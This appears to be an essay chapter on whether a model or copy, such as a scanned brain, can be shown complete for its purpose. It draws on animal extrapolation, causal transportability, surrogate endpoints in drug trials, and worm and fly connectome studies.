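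A more accurate model is not always more adequate, either. Parker discusses a model for choosing water policies in the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. The planners had five years to explore many possible policies, so they needed a model that ran quickly and gave roughly correct results about floods, droughts and their effects. A far more detailed model that took months to run would have been too slow. Modellers also sometimes leave out a process they know is operating, to see how much it contributes.

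This makes an archive of brain scans hard to assess, because the people who make it may not know what later users will want from it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) raises this difficulty for scientific data in general, with an example from the computer analysis of microbiomes. She argues that when different people generate and use data, adequacy for a purpose can stop being a good way to evaluate the data. The technicians who scan Ruth might aim to preserve the wiring of her neurons and succeed completely. If somebody later wanted to recover her moods from the file, the technicians' success would not show that the file was adequate for that purpose.

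### Naming the variables first

To apply the five conditions, one first needs a list of variables. Without it, there is nothing to map, no intervention to try and no error to measure. The mathematics of causal abstraction starts from a given list. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a formal treatment, assumes in most of its definitions that no variables are fundamentally hidden. In practice, people often have limited observations of the target and models whose workings are hard to follow. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists both among the main obstacles to evaluating a model.

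Suppose an engineer who has never heard of y has to approve a replacement for the toy machine. She lists the variables she knows, the input and the output, and tests the lookup table on every sequence of inputs. It passes every test, and she has made no mistake. She can discover the difference only after someone tells her that the machine has another part and that a person might one day need to change it. Nobody can yet list the relevant variables for Ruth, so a successful test of her copy would cover only the variables the testers thought to include.

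## Why completeness is hard to show before the relevant variables are known

The engineer who approved the lookup table could have learned about y from someone who had opened the original machine. Nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about the human brain, so nobody can simply check that a copy of one is complete, meaning that it includes every variable that matters for its purpose. Philosophers of science have long studied a closely related problem. Biologists who test drugs on rats, and economists who try a policy in one town before recommending it to another, have to judge whether two systems are alike in the ways that matter while they still understand one of them poorly.

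### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, examine how researchers draw conclusions about human disease from animal experiments. They argue that the animal must share some causal properties with people, that those properties must be connected with the effect the researchers want to predict, and that there must be no causally relevant difference between the animal and people. The last condition is by far the hardest to establish because it covers everything that might matter, including things nobody has examined.

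Evolution gives us reason to expect differences between species. Rats, for example, lack gall bladders. Two species can also have the same organs but differ in how those organs affect one another, and a small change in one part of a body can have large effects elsewhere. Species can even perform the same function by different mechanisms. Pigs and people both clear phenol from their bodies, but pigs do it mainly by attaching glucuronic acid to it and people mainly by attaching sulphate.

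The philosopher Daniel Steel, in his book *Across the Boundaries*, calls the resulting difficulty the extrapolator's circle. The argument goes as follows:

1. People study a model because they cannot learn what they want to know by studying the target directly.
2. A finding about the model is good evidence about the target only if the two are alike in the causal respects that produce the finding.
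3. Anyone who relies on the model therefore needs a reason to think that they are alike in those respects.
4. To have such a reason, one must already know how the relevant causes work in the target.
5. Someone who knew that could answer the question without the model.

If all of this is true, a model is either untrustworthy or unnecessary. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example. In one population, X causes Y by way of Z. Someone wants to know whether X also causes Y in a second population, so they check whether the mechanism is the same there. But confirming that X causes Z and Z causes Y in the second population already answers the question, so the evidence from the first population is not needed.

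A good track record can make knowledge of the mechanism unnecessary only if it covers harmless cases as well as harmful ones. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the thirty or so chemicals then known to cause cancer in people also cause it in laboratory rats at high doses. *Evading Causal Disanalogy* (LaFollette and Shanks 1996) replies that this ignores how rats react to harmless chemicals, and cites a finding that rodents developed cancers in response to 19 out of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in people. If one new chemical in ten is dangerous, and rats react to every dangerous chemical and to 95 per cent of the harmless ones, a positive test raises the probability that a chemical is dangerous only from 10 per cent to about 10.5 per cent.

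Even a better track record would support predictions only about cases like those already tested. If rats and people had reacted alike to 80 per cent of past chemicals, that would justify 80 per cent confidence about a new one only if the past chemicals were representative, and LaFollette and Shanks argue that judging this requires causal knowledge. Very similar chemicals can have different effects. Benzopyrene-(a) causes cancer in several species, but benzopyrene-(e), which differs only in the arrangement of its rings, does not. Similarly, a copy of Ruth might answer a thousand questions about the co-operative's accounts exactly as she would have, and still respond quite differently from her to a bereavement.

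A copy of a brain has one advantage over a rat as a model of a person. Its makers build it from measurements of the brain it is meant to replace, so they know a great deal about how the two are alike, but only in the features they measured. To show that the other features don't matter, they would need to know what those features do in the original.

### Checking only the stages that might differ

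Steel rejects the fourth step of the argument. He holds that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it concerns the right parts, and he proposes a method he calls comparative process tracing. A researcher first works out the whole process in the model, from cause to effect, then identifies the stages where the model and the target are most likely to differ and compares the two only there.

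She can sometimes save more work by looking for a bottleneck, a late stage that every influence of the cause must pass through. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y.

Here C is exposure to a chemical, Y is cancer, and C affects Y only through E. If the researcher finds that C affects E in the target as it does in the model, then the stages between C and E are either alike in both or different in ways that don't block C's influence on E. So she doesn't need to inspect X, A, Z and B one by one.

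Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on stored food. It causes liver cancer in rats but, in the tests he describes, not in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Testing the poison on volunteers would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process it, in work that Trott describes by quoting Steel in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The first phase of processing was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice destroyed the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats the poison then bound to DNA and produced a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells grown in a dish. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to people.

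This shows that the circle can be broken, although Reiss (2010), in a review of *Across the Boundaries*, questioned whether Steel had escaped it. The researchers already knew much about how livers process poisons and where species tend to differ, so they knew where to look. The method also depends on there being no way around the bottleneck. If C could reach Y by a second route that avoided E, a perfect match at E would not reveal a difference along that route.

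The conclusion is also quite weak. According to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's central theorem supports the inference that a cause has an effect in the same direction in the target as in the model, provided that the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the target population. It does not give the size of the effect. Russo adds that it does not establish the target's mechanism, since several mechanisms could produce the same pattern of results. A regulator deciding whether to limit aflatoxin in peanuts may need only the direction. Someone proposing to replace a brain needs far more, and for conscious experience there is no agreed bottleneck at which to make the comparison.

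Khosrowi's objection concerns the kind of evidence the method needs. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Governments more often want to predict the effect of something they have not yet done, which he calls predictive extrapolation.

His example is a programme that gives out free bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets reduced malaria in one place, but they work only if people hang them properly, and some people use them for fishing. A second place has never had any nets. Its records could show whether people who receive nets hang them, and whether people who hang them get less malaria, only if some people there had nets and others did not. Since nobody there has received or hung a net, no quantity of records will show how the mechanism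 works. The government could distribute some nets and observe the results, but it hoped to avoid running that experiment.

Khosrowi directs this objection at predictions that rely on statistical records, and he suggests other sources of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes or ask residents what they would do with a free net, although people may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to misreport it. Ruth could likewise describe how she would react to many things that have never happened to her, but not how her synapses would react.

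A copy that replaces a person is used mainly for prediction, because it has to respond to events the original never encountered. If the makers of Ruth's copy have only observations of her past, they are in much the same position as a government with no records of bed nets.

### When findings carry over

The mathematics of causation offers a second way out of the circle. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers can carry an effect measured by experiment in one population over to another population that they can only observe. They call an effect transportable if it can be carried over. Their method can determine this before anyone collects data, and if the effect is transportable, the method identifies which measurements to make in each population and how to combine them.

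The method starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher adds a marker pointing at each variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations, then applies the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting statements about interventions. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) states the main theorem, that an effect carries over if the rules can rewrite it so that the differences between the populations appear only in quantities that researchers can observe without an experiment. For ordinary causal effects, this condition is also necessary. If no such rewriting exists, the diagram and the data do not determine the effect in the second population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives examples of such diagrams.

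Imagine an experiment in one city in which a treatment cures 80 per cent of patients who don't take a daily vitamin pill and 40 per cent of those who do. Half of the patients take the pill, so the overall cure rate is 60 per cent. In a second city, 80 per cent of patients take it. Suppose the diagram says that the pill itself weakens the treatment, that nothing else that affects recovery also affects who takes the pill, and that the cities differ only in how many people take it. The right formula is then

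P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The term do(x) means that someone sets X to x, z stands for taking or not taking the pill, and the asterisks mark the second city. The predicted cure rate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40, or 48 per cent.

But perhaps the pill has no effect on recovery, and older patients, who recover less often, are more likely to take it. Perhaps the two cities also have the same mix of ages, and more people take the pill in the second city only because a pharmacist there gives it away. The treatment should then still cure 60 per cent of patients there. The experiment and the count of pill-takers are the same in both stories, so the researcher can decide whether to adjust only by using the diagram.

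This answers the argument that the problem is circular. The researcher didn't have to measure the treatment's effect in the second city, but she needed a correct diagram with a marker at every place where the cities might differ. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the two populations are alike at that point. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes both populations have the same variables and the same diagram, and that researchers already know which variables work differently.

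If two places differ only in how many people hang their bed nets, a researcher can correct for this by observing what share of recipients hang them in the second place. Suppose malaria affects 5 per cent of people with hung nets and 20 per cent of people with unhung ones. If 30 per cent of recipients in the second place hang theirs, the expected rate is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20, or 15.5 per cent. But if nobody there has ever received a net, the researcher cannot observe that share, and the formula lacks the input Khosrowi said would be missing.

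*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for finding suitable variables to adjust for when the causal diagram is unknown, but the method can choose only from variables that have been measured.

### Perfect agreement between different systems

Even perfect data can fail to reveal the correct diagram, as two simple systems show. In system A, a coin toss sets X to 0 or 1, and X then sets Y to the same value. In system B, a hidden coin toss sets both X and Y to the same value, and neither affects the other. Both systems produce the same data, with X and Y both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half.

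Now somebody forces X to be 1. In A, Y is then certain to be 1. In B, Y still follows the hidden coin, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. A model of B that treated X as the cause of Y would have fitted every past observation, but it would now be wrong half the time.

More observations do not help, because any series of a million undisturbed results is equally probable under A and B. Someone who began with even odds between them still has even odds at the end. Interventions are far more informative. If she forces X to 1 ten times and Y is 1 every time, that result was certain under A but had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under B, so the odds move from even to 1,024 to 1 in favor of A.

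Intervening on one variable can still leave other possibilities open. In system C, the coin sets Y and Y sets X. Forcing X has the same result in C as in B, and only forcing Y distinguishes them. In system D, Y copies X when another variable, W, is 0 and takes the opposite value when W is 1.

| System | How it works | Undisturbed, with W at 0 | Chance that Y = 1 if X is forced to 1 | Chance that X = 1 if Y is forced to 1 |
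|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A coin sets X, and X sets Y | X and Y always agree | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | A hidden coin sets both | X and Y always agree | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | A coin sets Y, and Y sets X | X and Y always agree | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | A coin sets X, and Y copies X unless W is 1 | X and Y always agree | 1 while W is 0, and 0 while W is 1 | 0.5 |

Observations of three or more variables can rule out some diagrams by showing which variables are statistically independent, but several diagrams usually remain. Allowing for a hidden variable, like the coin in B, adds more candidates.

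### Variables that never changed

System D is harder to detect than B. If W stays at 0 throughout the study, D behaves just like A, however often an experimenter forces X or Y. The difference appears only when W changes, which may first happen after the copy has replaced the original.

Khosrowi's equations show the same problem numerically. Suppose that raising X by one unit changes Y by b + gW, where b and g are fixed numbers. If b is 2 and W is always 0 in the data, the measured effect is 2 whatever g is. When W rises to 3, the effect stays at 2 if g is 0, rises to 5 if g is 1, and falls to −1 if g is −1. In the last case, an intervention that used to help now does harm. In Khosrowi's realistic example of such a reversal, extra teaching may help pupils benefit from school in one place but make them do worse in another, where classmates stigmatize them for needing it.

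Suppose researchers record Ruth's brain for a month in which she never has a fever. A model built from the recordings could match all of them and still leave out how temperature affects her neurons. Her doctors know that fevers exist, so they could ask for the model to be tested under fever conditions, but they couldn't ask for a test of a variable that nobody has thought of. A recording method can also miss a variable altogether. For example, the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* leaves out some chemical signals.

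### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical trials have long replaced some outcomes that matter to patients with closely associated measurements, called surrogate endpoints. A trial might record blood pressure instead of strokes, for example, because blood pressure changes within weeks and strokes may take years to occur.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out what a surrogate has to do. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To secure this, he required the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the second requirement is

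P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should not further help her predict the outcome. For example, if two patients have the same blood pressure, their risk of a stroke should not depend on whether one of them took a pill to reach it. This condition fails if the pill also affects the risk of a stroke in some other way.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how badly a plausible surrogate can mislead. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress the beats. Many doctors therefore prescribed the drugs, expecting them to save lives.

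The trial, which began in the United States in 1987, tested this reasoning under favorable conditions. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom a drug had worked entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to receive that drug or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the comparison had therefore already responded to it by the measure that doctors were using. The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they saw the deaths. After an average of ten months, the results for those drugs were as follows.

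| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3 per cent) | 26 (3.5 per cent) |

Patients on the drugs died at about 2.4 times the rate of patients on placebo, and most of the additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The usual explanation has two parts. First, extra beats are largely a sign of damaged heart muscle, and the damage itself raises the risk of death, much as the hidden coin in system B sets both X and Y. Second, the drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, which in damaged muscle can start a fatal rhythm. A count of extra beats did not measure this second way the drugs could affect the risk of death.

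Prentice's equation describes the failure well, but using it to predict the failure would have required data on deaths among people taking the drugs. To get those data, doctors would have needed the trial that the surrogate was meant to replace. A surrogate that passes the test with one drug may also fail with another, since the new drug may have a side effect that the old one lacked.

Some surrogates have done much better. Many patients receive chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery to prevent the cancer from returning. Researchers used to judge these treatments by how many patients were alive after five years. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomized trials to see whether they could instead use disease-free survival at three years, meaning survival without the cancer returning. The correlation between a treatment's effect on disease-free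 survival and its effect on overall survival was 0.92. In 23 of 25 comparisons, the two measures led to the same conclusion about whether a treatment worked.

The correlation is partly built in, because a death counts against both measures. But recurrence also comes late in the process by which colon cancer kills, close to what Steel would call a bottleneck, whereas extra heartbeats were not on the main causal path to death. Sargent and colleagues could also check the surrogate against the real outcome many times, whereas the heart doctors had relied on an association among patients who had not been randomly assigned to treatment. Even so, the evidence came from a particular group of treatments, mostly based on the drug fluorouracil. As later drugs kept patients alive longer after a recurrence, researchers had to wait longer to see a difference in survival, and five-year results became less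 informative.

### What the real material can contradict

The arrhythmia trial could prove the doctors wrong because the drugs acted on real hearts. A computer model in which extra beats caused death and the drugs' only effect was to suppress them would have shown the drugs saving lives, no matter how many times it was run.

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, makes this point in general terms in *Experiments versus models* (2005). She grants that a model can surprise the person who built it, because people seldom foresee everything that follows from their assumptions. But the results still follow from those assumptions. An experiment on the real material can also confound researchers by producing something that their theory cannot account for. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.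 Simulated players who care only about their own income accept any offer above zero. Real people often turn down a small share, and economists had to revise their theories to explain why. Morgan concludes that experiments have an advantage when their subjects are made of the same stuff as the part of the world that researchers want to understand.

Wendy Parker replied in *Does matter really matter?* (2009) that to justify the inference, the model must resemble the target in the respects relevant to the question, which may or may not include their material. Meteorologists who want to predict tomorrow's weather can rely much more on a computer simulation than on a laboratory tank of real air and water, because the simulation represents the relevant processes better. The aflatoxin case also supports her point, since a mouse's liver is made of much the same stuff as a person's and was still a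 poor guide to it.

Parker seems right about how to justify a conclusion when people know which similarities matter. Meteorologists, for example, know the main equations that govern air and can compare each forecast with the next day's weather. Morgan's point is about cases where people do not know what they have left out. An experiment on real tissue includes the causes at work in that tissue even if the experimenter has never heard of them, whereas a simulation has only the causes its programmers included and whatever follows from them.

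A record falls between a simulation and the original. A scan of Ruth's brain could contradict a theory about how synapses change with age, because the scanner measured her synapses rather than calculating them from the theory. The scan could not contradict a theory about a feature the scanner did not detect, but her preserved brain might, if preservation had not destroyed that feature.

### Completeness within stated limits

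People can still draw some conclusions about a target without knowing everything about it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes what to do when an effect only partly carries over. Researchers break the effect into components, use the ones they can determine, and place limits on the rest, which gives a range instead of a single number. Suppose a treatment cures 60 per cent of one type of patient, who make up 70 per cent of the target population, and nobody knows how it affects the remaining 30 per cent. The cured patients of the known type make up 42 per cent of the population, so the overall cure rate must lie between 42 per cent, if the treatment cures none of the others, and 72 per cent, if it cures all of them. That range may be enough to justify offering the treatment.

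The range holds for every target that fits the assumptions in the researchers' diagram. If the diagram omits an important cause, the true figure may fall outside the range.

Tests of a copy support a similarly limited conclusion. Suppose that Ruth's co-operative gives its new bookkeeping program 300 problems, chosen at random from the work she used to do, and it gets every one right. If the program's failure rate were 1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The members can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less than once in a hundred on work of that kind. But they learn very little about how it will perform in a year when the tax law changes, because none of the 300 problems came from such a year.

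Researchers can therefore show that a stand-in is complete for a named purpose and within a stated range. Formal comparisons in causal abstraction do this, always starting from a list of allowed interventions. The claim about colon cancer is similarly limited to certain treatments given after surgery and to survival over certain periods. When new drugs changed what happened after a recurrence, researchers could see which part of the claim to re-examine, and they had new patients to study. Correcting a copy of a single person in a comparable way would require the original, or at least some part of it that could still reveal what the copy lacked.

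## What brain wiring diagrams predict and what they leave out

Researchers who study the worm *C. elegans* can go back to the original as often as they like. The worm is about a millimetre long, cheap to keep, and has only 302 neurons, which are so alike from one animal to the next that biologists have named each one. In 1986 John White and colleagues published the first connectome, or wiring diagram, of a whole nervous system. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the work took fifteen years, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand through printed micrographs. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions (channels that pass electrical current directly between cells).

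Researchers who study this worm have had longer than anyone else to find out what a connectome can be used for. They might hope to use it to predict which neurons become active, predict what the animal does, or preserve whatever makes a particular animal worth keeping. A model could correctly predict that a fly will stick out its proboscis but be wrong about the activity of most of the fly's neurons, and it could predict both correctly without containing anything the fly had learned.

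White's team pieced together the 1986 map from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male, so it doesn't record any one worm. Later teams mapped about ten individuals separately and found that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between hermaphrodites of the same age. A biologist studying how worms in general move may be able to ignore these differences, but they could be what matters to someone who wants to keep a particular original.

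### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

For decades, researchers could not check the map against how signals travel through a living worm's brain. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the head. They used worms engineered so that every neuron carried one protein that activates it under a laser and another that glows when the neuron is active. Coloured labels let them tell the neurons apart. They held each worm still, aimed the laser at a single neuron for a fraction of a second, and recorded how the others responded. They repeated this with a different neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes.

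Across 113 worms, the researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Because responses varied a good deal between trials and between animals, they counted a pair as functionally connected only if the second neuron's activity differed reliably from its activity in recordings without stimulation. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met this strict standard. A separate test identified pairs that were reliably unconnected, and for many pairs the evidence was too weak to say either way.

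A signal can reach a neuron through several intermediate ones, so these results can't be compared directly with the map. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression, and they used common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each neuron in the simulation and calculated how strongly every other neuron should respond.

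Pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to be functionally connected than pairs several steps apart, and the pairs with the largest predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Overall, though, the simulation's predictions matched the measurements poorly. Some neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response, and many directly connected pairs were functionally unconnected. Across all pairs, R², a standard measure of fit, was below zero.

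R² compares a model's errors with the errors of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

Suppose three neurons respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and a model predicts 2, 2 and 1. Its squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, totaling 5. Guessing the average, 2, every time gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, totaling 2. R² is 1 minus the ratio of these totals, 1 − 5/2, or −1.5. A perfect model would score 1. By this measure, the predictions from the worm's anatomy were worse than giving every pair the same average response.

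The map might have had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. Anatomy often leaves both unclear. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases another. Randi and colleagues therefore let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without letting it add connections missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor, so better estimates of the listed connections were not enough to explain the measurements, at least in a model of this kind.

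### Signals that travel without synapses

Neurons can also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a suitable receptor. A connectome does not show where these chemicals go. Many of them are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons store in containers called dense-core vesicles. To find out how much neuropeptides contributed, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release the contents of these vesicles.

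In effect, the researchers altered the original to make it more like the model. If drifting chemicals caused part of the mismatch, worms without this kind of release should behave more as the map predicts. They did, although the agreement was still poor. The chemicals therefore explain some of the gap. The rest could come from other missing biology, mistaken assumptions in the simulation, or both.

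The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. These three types also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate without any synapses. Randi and colleagues think 53 is probably a minimum, since many pairs may use both synapses and drifting chemicals.

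Biologists had long known about neuropeptides but usually thought they acted slowly. Randi and colleagues expected synapses to carry most of the signals they would observe within 30 seconds. But some signals dependent on the vesicles that release neuropeptides took less than a second. So the map's users could have listed neuropeptides as a variable and still left them out of a model of fast activity, because they wrongly thought neuropeptides were too slow to affect it.

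The experiment has limits. The engineered worms were sluggish, moving at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and signals may travel differently in them. Stimulating one neuron at a time can't reveal effects that require two or more. If the simulation's assumptions about timing were wrong, they would have made the map seem less predictive than it is. But RID's strong effects and the directly connected pairs that did not respond are discrepancies visible without a simulation.

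Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons tend to be active together in unstimulated worms. A model based on the responses they had measured did better than either raw synapse counts or the simulation built from the connectome.

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of the peptide signals that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor and kept those that reacted at low concentrations. They then used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. They counted two neurons as connected if the first made a peptide, the second made a matching receptor, and the two were close enough for the peptide to travel between them.

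The map depends on how far peptides travel. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues rejected the strictest assumption, that a peptide acts only within its own layer of the nerve ring, because many receptors occur in layers where no neuron makes the matching peptide. If peptides stay within a bundle of nerve fibres, 34 per cent of all possible connections exist. If they can travel throughout a region such as the head, 44 per cent do. Chemical synapses form only 2.5 per cent of possible connections.

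In a network of 302 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 2,300 synaptic connections and at least 31,000 possible peptide connections. About two thirds of the pairs with a synaptic connection, 1,522 in all, also have a possible peptide connection, but these pairs account for no more than 5 per cent of the possible peptide connections. The two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses, so they look isolated on a map of synapses, but peptides could link them in both directions with much of the nervous system.

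Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred these connections from genes and test-tube reactions, so their map shows where signals could pass, not where or when they do. A neuron may make a peptide but rarely release it. Results from Randi and colleagues give the map some independent support, because many of their 53 candidate pairs included AVD neurons, which gene-expression data had already suggested were hubs of peptide signalling. But the map doesn't show how strong a connection is or how long its effects last, and a working model would need both, among other things.

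### Worm models that borrow from recordings

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, joined the worm's connectome to a simulated body. The project had direct electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels (the pores through which charged particles enter and leave a cell), so it filled the gaps with data from other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons send signals to the body but receive none back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet steer towards food or learn.

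BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards an attractive chemical. Its makers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the properties of the rest from similar neurons. They then used an optimization program to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would resemble real recordings. The model's movement shows that a network with this wiring can steer a worm-like body. It is much weaker evidence that the connectome determined how the body was steered, because the optimizer could adjust the synapses so freely.

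Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, were more selective. They modelled only 15 neurons that help a worm switch between crawling forwards and reversing. For each one, their equation is

τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ σ(xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i. The function fᵢ gives each neuron a low and a high level at which it tends to settle. The W terms represent gap junctions, whose relative strengths come from the connectome. The A terms represent chemical synapses, and σ lets a neuron affect others through them only when its activity is above zero. τ sets the overall speed, and β sets the weight of the gap junctions.

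The connectome determines which of the A terms are zero, but Morrison and Young estimated all the others, including their signs, from 22 recordings of living worms. They also fed in the recorded activity of 112 of the neurons that send signals to these 15, rather than modeling those neurons. The resulting model switches between forward and reverse in a realistic, irregular way, whereas two earlier network models settled into repeating cycles.

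This is an advance in explaining how a small circuit makes decisions, but the model gets most of its input from the worm it simulates. Morrison and Young left out two neurons with strong links to movement, PVC and DVA, because the recordings did not include them. They also ignored the signals that the 15 neurons send back to the other 112. To replace a worm with the model, someone would first have to find another source for the activity of those 112 neurons.

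According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They extrapolated from how the errors shrank with more data and estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. In the terms used earlier, this model is a simulation, since nothing in it has to correspond to the worm's synapses. It has no body or senses and predicts only how activity will continue.

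### Fly models that made good predictions

Work on the fruit fly suggests that connectomes are more useful for prediction than the worm alone would indicate. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They knew which neurons were connected, how many synapses each connection had, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The unknowns were how quickly each type of neuron reacts, its resting voltage, and how strong a single synapse is. By assuming that neurons of one type are alike, they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

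They then trained the network to detect motion in video clips, using no recordings from real flies, and compared its neurons with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Together, the best models predicted the right preference for all 32 types of neuron whose preference was known from experiments. The models also correctly predicted that two well-known families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect movement in particular directions, and that the neurons feeding into them do not distinguish between directions.

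Lappalainen and colleagues also tested which information the predictions depended on. Models with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted whether neurons preferred light or dark, but they were poor at predicting which direction of motion the motion-sensitive neurons preferred. Models that were trained on the task but included only which types of neuron connect to one another were poor at predicting activity. So the detailed wiring and the task were both important. A neuroscientist who did not already know that this part of the brain detects motion could not have used the method in the same way.

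Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the fly's whole central brain, about 127,000 neurons, without any training. They modelled every neuron in the same simple way. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level. The only number they could adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

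Researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulated fly brain and watched a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis. It responded every time. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, it responded in only one simulation out of 100, so the result depended on the actual wiring. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that activating them would make a fly less likely to extend its proboscis, unless the sugar was strong enough. Experiments on real flies confirmed both parts of this prediction.

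In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies with the model.

| | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Most types did nothing, however, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

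Shiu and colleagues set every neuron's resting activity to zero in their fly model, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect because there is nothing to suppress. In a real fly, inhibiting an inhibitory neuron can release a third neuron and produce a movement. They suspect the model missed this kind of effect in a neuron called Phantom. The model also failed with a neuron called Usnea, which matters for feeding but looks unimportant from its wiring. When they blocked the processing of neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as though the neuron had been silenced. The model leaves out neuropeptide signals, as does the worm's map.

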